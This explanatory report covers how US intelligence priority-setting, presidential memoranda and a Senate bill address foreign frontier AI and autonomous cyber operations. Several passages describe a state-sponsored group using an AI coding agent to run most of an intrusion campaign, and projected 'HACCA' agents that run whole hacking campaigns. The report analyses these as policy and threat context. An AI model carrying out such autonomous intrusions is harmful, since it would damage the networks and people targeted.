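# How Governments Prioritise Intelligence Collection on Frontier AI and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities

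## What does it mean to make frontier AI an intelligence priority?

An intelligence priority is a subject that a government has formally ranked for its intelligence agencies to collect and report on. Terrorism, cybercrime and the spread of weapons are long-standing examples. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a newer candidate. When a government makes it a priority, collectors and analysts are told to find out what foreign developers are building and who will use it, and funding tends to follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* called the secret US ranking system, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF), "perhaps the single most important administrative tool for managing the U.S. intelligence enterprise".

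The resulting reports have few readers. Under US law, these are the President, the National Security Council, the heads of departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress.

### From a question to a report

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes the work of its 18 member organisations as a six-step cycle: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Real examples are secret, so an invented one shows what happens at each step.

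Suppose an official on the National Security Council staff wants to know whether a certain foreign laboratory will soon have a model that can break into a well-defended network without a human operator. The answer might help her decide whether to pay for emergency repairs to electricity companies' computer systems this year or spread the cost over five. Her question competes with those from every other department. Foreign frontier AI becomes a priority if senior officials agree that it matters enough to be added to the ranked list.

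Nobody can point a satellite at "foreign frontier AI", however. Staff who manage collection have to break the priority down into collection requirements, the specific questions or items of information that they task collectors to obtain. How many advanced chips does the laboratory run at its newest site? Has it tested the model against a simulated company network, and how far did the model get? Does the country's security service have access? Under the directive that governs the US system, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, requirements carry common codes that tie them to the priorities they serve. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence; the Director, or DNI, coordinates the US agencies.)

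Collection comes next, and the agencies sort it by type of source:

- Human intelligence comes from people, here perhaps an engineer who has left the laboratory. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* corrects a common picture of it: overt collectors, such as military attachés, do most of this work.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, for instance messages between the laboratory's managers and a ministry.
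- Imagery intelligence comes from photographs, radar and similar sensors, which might show new power lines and cooling equipment at a data centre.
- Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can read or buy, such as research papers, job advertisements and commercial databases.

It is slightly unclear where bought data fits. On its public page, ODNI counts commercial databases as open source, but the title of one standard in its *Intelligence Community Directives* lists "commercially available information" as a separate item. The official scheme also has two more technical types: geospatial intelligence, which combines imagery with mapping data, and measurement and signature intelligence, which identifies objects and events by their physical traces.

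The collected material arrives raw, so translators put the intercepted messages into English, technicians prepare the images, and an analyst works out what the evidence shows. The power supply at the site could serve a large training run or an ordinary cloud business. The engineer left eight months ago, so the engineer's information may be out of date. A published paper reports good results on a hacking test, but other laboratories regard the test as easy. The analyst writes a judgement and states how uncertain it is: the laboratory will probably have such a model within a year, but there is no good information on whether the security service can use it. Agencies call a report like this "all-source" if it draws on every available type of source. The report goes to the official who asked for it, and the missing information about the security service becomes a new collection requirement.

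So the cycle starts again, usually before the first round has ended. It can also break down at the point of delivery. In The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, eight current and former officials and people with knowledge of the matter said intelligence sharing with Congress and across the federal government had slowed, and at times stopped, during President Trump's second term. Two of the officials said the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the analytical group inside ODNI. A CIA spokesperson answered that the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. Whoever is right, ranking a subject highly directs collectors to look at it but does not guarantee that the findings reach the person who needs them.

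### Frontier AI, agents and autonomous operations

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks (standard tests of ability) or similar assessments. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which refers to "frontier models" without defining them.

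The 2024 definition remains useful because it shows two difficulties for intelligence collectors. First, the frontier moves, so unlike a type of missile, a model that falls within the priority this year may be unremarkable the next. Second, a public benchmark can rank only models that outsiders can test or whose developers report a score. If a foreign laboratory keeps its best model to itself, an agency has to estimate that model's ability from indirect signs.

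US government terminology can also mislead. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its correspondence, documents and non-legislative policies, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *ترمب يعيّن مدير الاستخبارات الوطنية قائداً جديداً لملف الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Officials have begun using the term. In MeriTalk's *DOJ CIO Nikki Collier on Fighting Cyber Threats at Machine Speed*, the Justice Department's chief information officer talks about using "SI" to sort through security logs. In US government documents written after the order, "super intelligence" may therefore mean ordinary software, and the term does not imply that machines surpass people.

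Agentic AI means AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. A model that explains a software flaw to a user is not working as an agent, but the same model can be connected to a command line and told to get into a network. It will then run a scan, read the result, choose a tool, and try another if the first fails. The difference is largely in the surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, and in the permissions the model is given. An agency can therefore know exactly which model a foreign group has and still misjudge what the group can do with it.

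An autonomous cyber operation is an intrusion or attack in which an AI system rather than a human operator makes most of the tactical decisions, such as which machine to try next, which stolen password to use and what to copy. People may still choose the victim and the purpose. Most of the debate refers to one public example from November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets. The group automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by researchers who had just completed a study of such systems for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. By June 2026, similar language was in use in Congress. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation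 and Security EO One Pager* (2026), a briefing sheet on an executive order, warned of AI that can "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input".

The same researchers coined the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for a more advanced kind of system, one that runs whole cyber campaigns by itself at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. To qualify, it must be able to carry out operations that now require roughly tens of experienced hackers working over several months, with a budget of at least a million dollars. That budget is for human teams, and the same operation could cost much less when an AI system runs it. The researchers chose this level because they think it is where opportunistic break-ins give way to sustained campaigns with strategic effects. Their example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed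 in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

An operation can therefore be autonomous and still fall well short of a HACCA. The Just Security article suggests reading the Claude Code campaign as a state trying out the components of a HACCA one at a time. Based on current trends, it projects, with caveats, that HACCAs could be technically feasible before the end of the decade. It proposes that the United States list HACCAs and hostile use of agentic AI in the NIPF.

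### Collecting on AI, and three things that resemble it

People who discuss AI and intelligence agencies together may mean any of four activities. Two national security memoranda, issued two years apart, contain good examples.

An intelligence priority on frontier AI would direct collection on foreign AI. In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers chips, data centres, models and applications, as well as foreign AI policies that threaten US security or competitiveness.

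*Protecting domestic AI from foreign spies* is defensive work, in which agencies help American companies guard their secrets. Section 4(c) of the same memorandum has agencies form partnerships with willing companies, help them vet staff and secure data centres, and share warnings about "malicious distillation attacks", in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities.

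*Using AI inside the agencies* means adopting it as a tool for intelligence work. The memorandum gives the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can acquire the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. An analyst who has a chatbot summarise intercepted cables about a grain harvest is using AI in this sense, but isn't learning anything about anyone's AI.

*Publicly tracking what AI can do* does not require spies. Companies, academics and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, for example on a simulated network. They publish many of the results, but a Just Security article recommends keeping the procedures for realistic hacking tests private, because developers who train models to pass such a test may speed up the development of the abilities it measures.

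It is easy to take one of these for another, even with the document in hand. In NSM-25, President Biden gave National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review the President's intelligence priorities and the NIPF in connection with AI. That sounds like an instruction to find out what foreign models can do. The text is about something else: the review was to improve the identification of foreign intelligence threats *to* the American AI industry and to related sectors such as chip making. A government could carry out such a review in full, have AI all over its priority list as a thing to protect, and still devote little effort to the capabilities of foreign laboratories. (The memorandum also had a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, so the public text does not settle what the Biden administration asked for on that side.)

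The division of jobs in Washington adds to the confusion. In October 2026 President Trump also put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of domestic AI policy, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). Clayton now leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that, according to Okaz, must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days and coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious institutions and others. The official who directs secret collection abroad therefore also talks to American companies about their products. When his office refers to an "AI threat", listeners have to work out whether it is speaking about intelligence or domestic policy.

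Collection on foreign AI and public tracking of capabilities are the most closely related, because both feed a government's situational awareness, or its current knowledge of what AI systems can do, who has them and how they are used. How much of this public research can supply largely determines what intelligence agencies still need to collect. Secret collection is expensive and puts people and methods at risk, so it makes little sense to use it for facts that a public test already supplies, such as how well a foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) performs on a simulated network. But a public test will not reveal who plans to attack with the model, or what its developer has decided not to release.

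### The limits of public evidence

Governments mostly keep their ranked lists of intelligence priorities secret because the lists reveal gaps in what they know, and a foreign laboratory that saw one would learn what to hide. ODNI's directive requires officials to weigh the risks of exposing the priorities. Under the directive, a version of the US priorities matrix goes to partners in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but there is no provision for a public version.

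Outsiders can work only from directives, laws, budgets, published assessments and officials' statements, each of which is evidence of something slightly different. Directives tend to show procedure. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), for example, requires senior officials to update the President's list at least every two years but does not disclose what is on it. Laws and presidential memoranda show what someone ordered, though sometimes only in part. NSPM-11, for instance, provides for a classified annex. A budget can show that money moved without showing which question it was meant to answer. Published assessments, such as the annual threat assessment that Congress requires from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2021), give conclusions in a form suitable for the public but are a poor guide to how much effort went into each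 subject.

Outsiders can easily misread a document like the US directive. John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, signed the current version on 7 January 2021, and ODNI did not post it on its website until March. The Federation of American Scientists compared it with the 2015 text and found that Ratcliffe had removed every reference to an Obama-era presidential directive limiting signals intelligence. When the Federation asked, an ODNI spokesperson said the limits were still in effect, although the deletion suggested otherwise and nobody explained it.

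The absence of frontier AI from a public document is weak evidence that it ranks low. An order to prioritise it is much stronger evidence, but it proves only that the order was given. President Trump told the DNI in June 2026 to prioritise collection on foreign AI, and it is reasonable to infer that the subject has since risen in the NIPF. No public document shows how high it now ranks or whether the collection has produced anything useful.

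## How does the United States decide what its agencies collect?

When President Trump told the DNI in June 2026 to prioritise foreign AI, he started a procedure whose rules are public even though its results are secret. Most of those rules are in two documents. Intelligence Community Directive 204, which ODNI issued in 2007 and reissued in 2015 and January 2021, is the Director's instruction on running the NIPF. National Security Memorandum 12, which President Biden signed in July 2022, covers the President's role.

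The system dates back to at least July 2003, when the Director of Central Intelligence issued a priorities directive. Congress had not yet created the DNI's post. ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007), the first version of Directive 204, cancelled that earlier directive. The National Security Act requires the Director to set priorities, so a Director cannot simply stop keeping a list.

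### The President's list and the Director's matrix

The United States uses two lists to set its intelligence priorities. One, the President's Intelligence Priorities, identifies the subjects that matter most to the White House. Under the 2022 White House memorandum, the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main departments, updates this list and recommends it to the President. The council's staff can do preparatory work in a smaller, restricted committee. If the deputies cannot agree, the question goes to the cabinet members on the Principals Committee, and if they cannot agree either, the President decides.

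The NIPF is the Director's more detailed answer to that list, and it must also account for what other departments need. In 2007 ODNI described it as having three parts: topics that the President has approved, a process for assigning priorities to countries and non-state actors under each topic, and a matrix that displays the results. Each ranking therefore applies to a topic and an actor together. In a hypothetical ranking for chemical weapons, a country with an active programme might be near the top, a country with an old stockpile in the middle, and a militia that once tried to buy the ingredients lower still. AI could likewise rank very high for China and hardly at all for anyone else, so it may have no single place on the list. None of the public texts gives the full scale, although the 2022 memorandum mentions a "Priority 1".

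ODNI has reworked the procedure twice, and the three versions differ in more than wording.

| | 2007 | 2015 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the NIPF | "sole mechanism" for setting priorities | "primary mechanism" | the system "directed by the President" |
| Who sets the top level | The President, after a cabinet-level review | The President and the National Security Advisor, through guidance | The President and the National Security Advisor |
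| Timetable | Twice a year | A new edition every year, a review every quarter | "Routine" reviews at no stated interval |
| Who runs it for the Director | Deputy for analysis | Deputy for intelligence integration | Deputy for mission integration |
| Rule on signals intelligence | None | Officials weigh its value against the risks of exposure, including to privacy | None |

The timetable has changed most. In 2007 the President approved the topics twice a year. The 2022 memorandum calls for a new presidential list only once every two years, and the current directive sets no deadline for the matrix. Officials can meet more often, but AI changes so fast that the scheduled review may come too late to be of much use. It therefore matters a lot how easily the Director can change a ranking between reviews.

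### Who proposes a ranking and who approves it

Under the 2021 version, ODNI takes proposals from users and producers of intelligence. The users are Cabinet secretaries and heads of departments that need intelligence support. The producers are the heads of the intelligence agencies, the National Intelligence Managers (officials who each look after a region or subject on the Director's behalf) and the functional managers, who each look after a type of collection. The directive lets producers base recommendations on customers' needs and known gaps in information. They can also recommend "areas for de-emphasis", which matters because raising every priority would not help collectors decide what to collect first.

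Since 2021 each topic has had an Intelligence Topic Expert, a senior government official who may come from outside the intelligence agencies. The expert decides between the agencies' and policymakers' proposals and makes a recommendation to the Director. The Deputy Director for Mission Integration picks the experts, gathers the input and manages the framework from day to day. The President and the National Security Advisor determine the top tier, and the Director approves the priorities as a whole.

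The experts probably have considerable quiet influence. When a subject is only one part of a wider topic, the attention it gets depends on how seriously that topic's expert takes it. No public document names the experts or lists the topics they cover.

### From ranking to collection, spending and checks

Once the priorities are ranked, collection managers write requirements to meet them. Unless the President directs otherwise, the Director approves those requirements and settles conflicts over them, such as when two departments want the same satellite to photograph different places on the same morning. The Secretary of Defense can also task collection under plans that both he and the Director have approved. The National Intelligence Collection Board advises on where collection no longer matches the priorities.

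On paper, agency budgets are now tied less closely to the intelligence priorities than they were. In 2007 ODNI told the agencies to "allocate resources consistent with national intelligence priorities", and made the Director's chief financial officer responsible for seeing that the budget reflected them. *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* (2007), a note by the Federation of American Scientists, described a process for ranking competing needs and "allocating resources accordingly". Under the ODNI text from 2015 onwards, the priorities only "inform" budgets. This change of wording is weak evidence about actual spending, and agencies may have followed the priorities as closely in 2016 as in 2008. But the current text does not require an agency to move a particular sum when a ranking changes.

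Outsiders cannot check how the United States divides its intelligence budget. In April 2026, the Director of National Intelligence disclosed only the total requested for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, $81.9 billion. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the breakdown is in a classified schedule that has the force of law.

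There are more checks inside the government. Agencies deposit their reports in the Library of National Intelligence, a shared repository that ODNI uses to assess how well collection and analysis have responded to each priority. The Deputy Director for Mission Integration reports on this to the Director every year, and the functional managers report by 1 July on the state of their type of collection. The Director reports annually to the President. The directive does not provide for a public version of any of these reports.

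A repository of this kind makes activity easy to track, so ODNI can see when the number of reports carrying a certain code doubles. It is harder to tell from a count whether anyone learned what they needed to know, and a subject without its own code is hard to count at all. The directive partly addresses this by also calling for input from the departments that receive intelligence when ODNI evaluates the agencies' performance.

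Under the 2015 text, the managers and agency heads had to tell the Director each year how they had adjusted collection and analysis in response to changed priorities. This was a direct test of whether the list affected the agencies' work. The 2021 text replaced this requirement with broader annual evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists described most of the 2021 revision, apart from a few notable changes, as "minor rewording". That is fair for much of it, but this change seems to matter, although ODNI may still collect the same information through the broader evaluations.

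### Changing a priority between reviews

Only the Director may change a priority. The current directive allows this only when the President or the National Security Advisor directs it, when a routine review recommends it, or when the Director acts ad hoc to deal with an emerging national security issue. Trump's instruction on foreign AI falls under presidential direction. Acting ad hoc would let the Director raise a subject's priority without an order, and the managers and agency heads may request such a change at any time.

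The 2022 memorandum also gives the Director a faster way to respond to "emerging threats or crisis events". In consultation with the National Security Advisor, the Director may raise any item in the NIPF to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time. The White House text refers to "period(s)" and sets no maximum number, so successive extensions could in principle keep an item at Priority 1 for years. The time limit is presumably meant to stop a temporary crisis from permanently displacing the President's own choices.

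The power covers only items "within the NIPF", so the Director would first have to add a missing subject under the ad hoc rule. The memorandum provides no money for the elevation, so an agency that moves linguists and interception time to the new Priority 1 has to take them from other work, unless Congress or the agency's own reserves make up the difference. In response to a hacking campaign run by AI agents, the Director could probably act within days if the NIPF already had an item on the responsible country's cyber operations, but finding people who understand the agents would take longer.

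No published presidential order appears to have changed any of this since 2022, though a classified order could have replaced Biden's 2022 memorandum without outsiders knowing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) is the most likely source of confusion because it has the same number as Biden's memorandum. Trump's document covers the cybersecurity of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer networks, as do the two older documents it rescinds.

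Directive 204 also seems unchanged. In July 2026, the FAS index of directives still listed the January 2021 version as the latest. The directive therefore still cites NSPD-26, a presidential directive that Biden revoked in 2022. His memorandum supplies equivalent authority, so the outdated citation probably makes no practical difference. But someone who reads only the directive will not find the two-year cycle or the 180-day power.

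### The extra review for signals intelligence

In January 2021, Ratcliffe deleted a passage in the 2015 version that required officials who set priorities to weigh the value of signals intelligence activities against the harm that exposure could do to foreign policy, international agreements, privacy, intelligence sources, and defence, commercial, economic and financial interests. The passage came from Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama issued after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Ratcliffe kept only the general duty to weigh the value of intelligence against the risk of exposing the priorities themselves.

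A newer order has since overtaken the deletion. In October 2022 Biden revoked part of the Obama directive and signed the White House's *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), also known as Executive Order 14086. Under this order, the Director must obtain an assessment from ODNI's Civil Liberties Protection Officer before presenting the NIPF to the President. The officer looks at every priority in the framework, with regard to the signals intelligence that it is likely to generate, and assesses whether:

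- it advances at least one of twelve legitimate objectives, such as understanding a foreign government's capabilities or protecting against foreign cyber threats;
- it avoids the prohibited purposes, which include suppressing dissent and disadvantaging people because of their race or religion;
- officials gave appropriate consideration to the privacy and civil liberties of all persons, whatever their nationality, when they established it.

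The officer has no veto. If the Director disagrees with the assessment, the President receives both views.

The order calls a priority that has passed this review "validated", and agencies may collect signals intelligence only after determining that the particular activity is necessary to advance a validated priority. A priority's rank determines how much effort the subject gets, but rank alone does not meet this requirement. Agencies must also consider less intrusive sources, including diplomatic and public ones, and prefer them where they are available, feasible and appropriate.

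The rules are tighter still for bulk collection, in which an agency gathers large quantities of data without using identifiers or search terms. Agencies may use such data for six purposes, which include protecting against foreign cyber threats but not learning about a foreign government's capabilities in general. The order also forbids collecting foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. An agency could intercept a foreign AI laboratory's plans if the aim was to protect national security, but not if it was to help an American competitor.

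If the normal process cannot keep up with a new or evolving requirement, the President or the head of an intelligence agency may set a priority directly, applying the same three criteria "to the extent feasible". This is sensible in an emergency, but it also means that review is likely to be lightest for the most novel subjects, where officials have the least experience of what collection will pick up.

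### Ransomware and the sense of Congress

Neither the directive nor the memorandum gives Congress a role in the ranking. Members who want a threat on the list have to write it into legislation, as they did with ransomware, malicious software used to lock or steal data for ransom.

Commentary at the time made this sound decisive. The National Law Review's *Ransomware Reckoning New Bill Changes Game* said the Senate's bill "elevates ransomware to a national intelligence priority". Congress eventually enacted Section 6508 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) under a heading that gives the same impression, "Deeming ransomware threats to critical infrastructure as national intelligence priority".

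The text underneath is weaker. It expresses the "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force, that the Director "should deem" such threats a priority in the NIPF. The Director could disagree and leave the list unchanged without breaking the law. A statute already obliges the Director to set priorities, so Congress could presumably have named one in binding language, but it chose not to in the final act.

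What section 6508 did require was a report. The Director, in consultation with the Director of the FBI, had 180 days to describe the implications of ransomware for national security, which put the deadline in the middle of 2025. The report had to cover:

- the people and groups that pose the greatest threat, with individual attacks attributed to them where possible;
- the places they work from;
- the infrastructure and techniques they commonly use;
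- any ties to governments that could get in the way of countering them.

The report had to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The act told the Director to send it to certain committees but did not require publication. In a neighbouring section, also a statement of opinion, Congress named eighteen ransomware actors, including Conti, REvil and LockBit, and urged the government to treat them as hostile foreign cyber actors.

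Nothing public shows that collection changed afterwards. This is hard to interpret, partly because the agencies were already paying attention to ransomware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Ransomware Costly and Impactful and Now a Staple National Security Risk* noted that, by 2024, three successive annual threat assessments from ODNI had mentioned it. If ransomware already ranked high, the Director could have agreed fully with Congress without changing what the agencies collected.

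The trend in the ransomware threat is also weak evidence of whether the 2025 act increased intelligence collection. Stifel (2026), in *Online Scams Crypto Fraud and Digital Extortion*, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that the national security threat from ransomware had decreased over five years, thanks in part to the committee's work. She heads the Ransomware Task Force, so she is well placed to judge, though perhaps also inclined to see progress. Her five years began long before the act, and police operations or better backups could explain an improvement as easily as extra intelligence could. Telling these causes apart would require knowing how many collectors worked on ransomware before and after the act, and the government keeps that sort of figure secret.

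### Section 607: a priority or a report?

In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee used almost the same formula again in section 607 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), headed "Countering hostile foreign cyber actors as a national intelligence priority". In its explanation of the bill, published in August, the committee describes only a report that the Director and the FBI must prepare and does not mention a priority.

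The bill contains both a statement of priority and a reporting requirement, but only the reporting requirement is binding. One subsection expresses the sense of Congress that the Director "should treat" work against these actors as a priority in the NIPF. The next would require the Director, in consultation with the FBI's Director, to report to Congress within 180 days. The committee's summary accurately describes this requirement, while the section's heading accurately reflects the priority its drafters want.

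Section 607 goes further than the ransomware provision in a few respects. Its suggested priority covers "collection, analysis, and disruption", so the senators want agencies to interfere with these groups as well as watch them. It calls the groups "valid targets for intelligence operations under existing intelligence authorities", which encourages the agencies without giving them new powers. The Director would also have to publish the unclassified report, which would let outsiders see what the government knows, though the report need not cover how much effort went into finding out.

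The "hostile foreign cyber actors" in the bill are chiefly scam networks. The bill names eight of them, including Prince Group and Huione Group, but does not limit the term to those eight. It cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that Americans lose $119 billion a year to online scams. The sense-of-Congress text does not mention AI, so it is weak evidence of an AI priority. As of the committee's August report, the bill was on the Senate calendar and had not become law.

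Other parts of the same bill would change the offices that run the NIPF. The deputy who manages the framework would become an assistant director. Section 302 would repeal the statutory basis of the National Intelligence Management Council, which Congress first put into law in the fiscal 2025 act. The Director could keep a similar council without a statute. The bill would authorise $568 million for the Director's management account, compared with $666 million in the 2025 act, though both figures exclude classified additions, which could narrow or widen the gap.

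### Binding orders that leave the ranking alone

Congress took a different approach to biotechnology in the 2025 act, giving the Director 120 days to produce a strategy on threats from biotechnologies, including how best to counter foreign adversaries that use them against the United States. It also required him to appoint experts to spend 90 days assessing how well the agencies could detect foreign threats involving biological data. The experts then had to brief the intelligence committees and include timelines with their recommendations.

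None of these provisions mentions the NIPF. Congress addressed priorities only once, when it gave the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, a part of ODNI, the job of "providing analytic priorities" to the agencies on biological threats, in support of the departments responsible for public health. This guides analysts, but the Director still sets the ranking that guides collectors. The biotechnology provisions are nevertheless stronger than the ransomware provision because they legally bound the Director. Even so, a strategy may not be carried out, and there is no public account of what collectors did differently once this one existed.

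Section 611 of the 2027 bill offers a better way to tell whether collection has changed than the ransomware provision or section 607, neither of which requires figures for each agency's funding and staffing. In section 611, the Senate Intelligence Committee would create a task force to warn of Chinese military aggression against Taiwan. Its members would have to agree on a common set of indicators, the observable signs that an attack is coming, and develop collection requirements to match. Within 180 days, they would report to the intelligence and defence committees how much money and how many full-time staff each participating agency was contributing.

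## What have the White House and Congress told US agencies to learn about AI?

Since October 2024 the White House has published several instructions to the intelligence agencies about AI, and the Senate Intelligence Committee has drafted more. Most are about protecting American AI or using AI inside the agencies. The clearest order to find out what other countries are building is one sentence in President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which leaves nearly all the detail to the Director.

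### The 2024 memorandum

The review of intelligence priorities that President Biden ordered in NSM-25 was about foreign threats to American AI rather than the abilities of foreign models. The White House gave its reasoning just before the order, writing that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI research and that competitors had already used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to get at American science. Collectors working on such a priority would try to find out which American laboratories a foreign service was targeting and whom it had recruited there.

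As another defensive measure, Biden gave ODNI 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them.

Both orders came due after Biden left office. He signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, so the 90-day deadline for the review of priorities fell on 22 January 2025, two days after his term ended. His staff may have finished early, but no public document shows that they made recommendations or that the Director changed the NIPF in response. The supply-chain deadline fell in April. By then, President Trump had ordered senior officials to terminate Biden's measures regulating advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). NSM-25 itself remained in effect until June 2026.

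Other parts of the memorandum dealt more directly with what AI can do. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a quick, classified way to test models' ability to detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats. The Department of Energy had to try to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Biden wanted the department to be able to move open-weight, company-owned and government-owned models into its test facilities.

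That wording does not exclude a Chinese open-weight model, but the testers could not have accessed a system that a foreign laboratory had not released.

One economic order gave the director of the National Economic Council 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's "relative competitive advantage", which could cover chips, capital, skilled workers and computing power. Economists need information about foreign competitors to judge a relative advantage, but the published text does not task any intelligence agency with providing it.

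These orders bound federal agencies, while companies took part in testing voluntarily. ODNI and several departments had to report to the President on what they had done within 270 days, and then every year for at least five years. ODNI's report had to include full accounts from the CIA, the National Security Agency and two other agencies. The reports would have let the White House track whether agencies were complying, but the requirement ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum. The rescission did not by itself undo any change to the NIPF, because under Directive 204 a ranking stays in place until the Director changes it.

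The administration's public reasons for rescinding NSM-25 had little to do with intelligence collection. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The administration may have dropped the review of intelligence priorities simply because it was in the same document.

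### From the AI Action Plan to a presidential order

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended that the intelligence agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. They were to do this with the Department of Energy, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and White House staff. Unlike Biden's review, the recommendation concerned the foreign projects themselves, but it was weaker than an order and had no deadline.

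There is no public account of what the agencies did about it over the next eleven months. Trump returned to the subject in June 2026. Officials may have wanted a firmer basis for work that was going well, or an order because little had happened.

Trump issued an executive order on 2 June and NSPM-11 on 6 June, by Klare's dating. Klare sees the two together as a shift towards a "more cautious, custodial stance" by an administration that had at first placed relatively few limits on technology firms.

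The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* mostly directs agencies to learn about weaknesses at home. Officials work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The budget office had 30 days to look for grant money for AI tools that detect such flaws, and the personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Agencies that do this work well will learn more about what an attacker's AI could exploit, but not which attackers have that AI.

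Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 contains the order on foreign AI. The Director must carry it out in coordination with the agencies, and no later public order appears to have withdrawn it. The White House made it very broad, with a definition of the "AI technology stack" that includes data pipelines, labelling systems and the security measures around models. A foreign laboratory's security matters to the United States because criminals or a third country could steal the laboratory's models.

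But Trump did not rank the items or single out frontier models, agents or hacking tools. A collector could arguably follow the order as faithfully by finding out which chatbot a foreign tax office has bought as by learning what an unreleased model can do to a power company's network.

The grammar also makes the scope uncertain. The sentence lists technologies, applications, uses, governance and policies, then adds "that pose a threat to United States national security" and to two other interests. The Director can ignore harmless foreign AI if those words apply to the whole list, but has to cover it if they apply only to governance and policies.

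Trump's order on foreign AI also does not mention the NIPF, which Biden named in an order about protecting American companies. Trump's order uses only the verb "prioritize", so the Director could comply by adding a topic to the matrix, raising the rank of an existing one, or having collection managers write new requirements under a topic such as Chinese technology. These options would lead to quite different amounts of work.

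The public text contains little that would hold the Director to any of these requirements. Section 4(e) has no deadline and does not require the Director to report on the results, though Trump set deadlines elsewhere in section 4, such as 90 days to plan for more computing power. The Secretary of State must develop a strategy for dealing with these threats alongside allies and sharing the Director's findings with them, also with no deadline. The memorandum provides no new money, since all of it is subject to available appropriations.

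Some of the missing detail may be in the classified annex. Trump required the annex within 90 days, or by early September 2026 going by Klare's date. It could contain a ranking, a list of foreign laboratories or nothing about collection.

### Why a threat assessment is a poor substitute

The ranking is secret, and the space that AI gets in the agencies' annual threat assessment is not a reliable measure of its priority, because the assessment presents what analysts have already concluded rather than what agencies have been told to learn next.

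The assessment is good evidence of what the agencies are willing to say publicly about AI, but weak evidence of what they are trying to find out. Analysts could write several confident pages about a foreign government's AI strategy from its published plans, with almost no secret collection. They might write one vague line about hacking by AI agents because they know very little about it, and that ignorance could be why the subject ranks high as a collection priority. They might also leave something out of the public version because their best information came from a source they need to protect.

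### The eleven AI sections of the Senate bill

Congress can demand information from the agencies directly, and the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed to do so in its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. Title VII of the version the committee placed on the calendar on 20 May 2026 is entirely about AI. The bill is not binding unless Congress enacts it.

| Section | What it would require | Main subject |
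|---|---|---|
| 701 | A pilot programme to share threat information with American AI developers | Work with developers |
| 702 | A review of how AI informs decisions on lethal targets | Agencies' own use |
| 703 | Policies on testing AI, tracking incidents and using AI agents | Agencies' own use |
| 704 | A test-bed for AI security researchers | Work with developers |
| 705 | Reports every 180 days on new uses of AI that agencies are considering | Agencies' own use |
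| 706 | Labels on AI output that could inform lethal targeting | Agencies' own use |
| 707 | Research on how the agencies' AI could cause unintended escalation | Agencies' own use |
| 708 | Research on hostile AI systems that interact with the agencies' systems | Foreign capability, in part |
| 709 | Assessments before certain exports and international AI agreements | Foreign capability, in part |
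| 710 | A review of how the government handles security flaws in AI systems | Security flaws |
| 711 | Limits on models linked to child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Agencies' own use |

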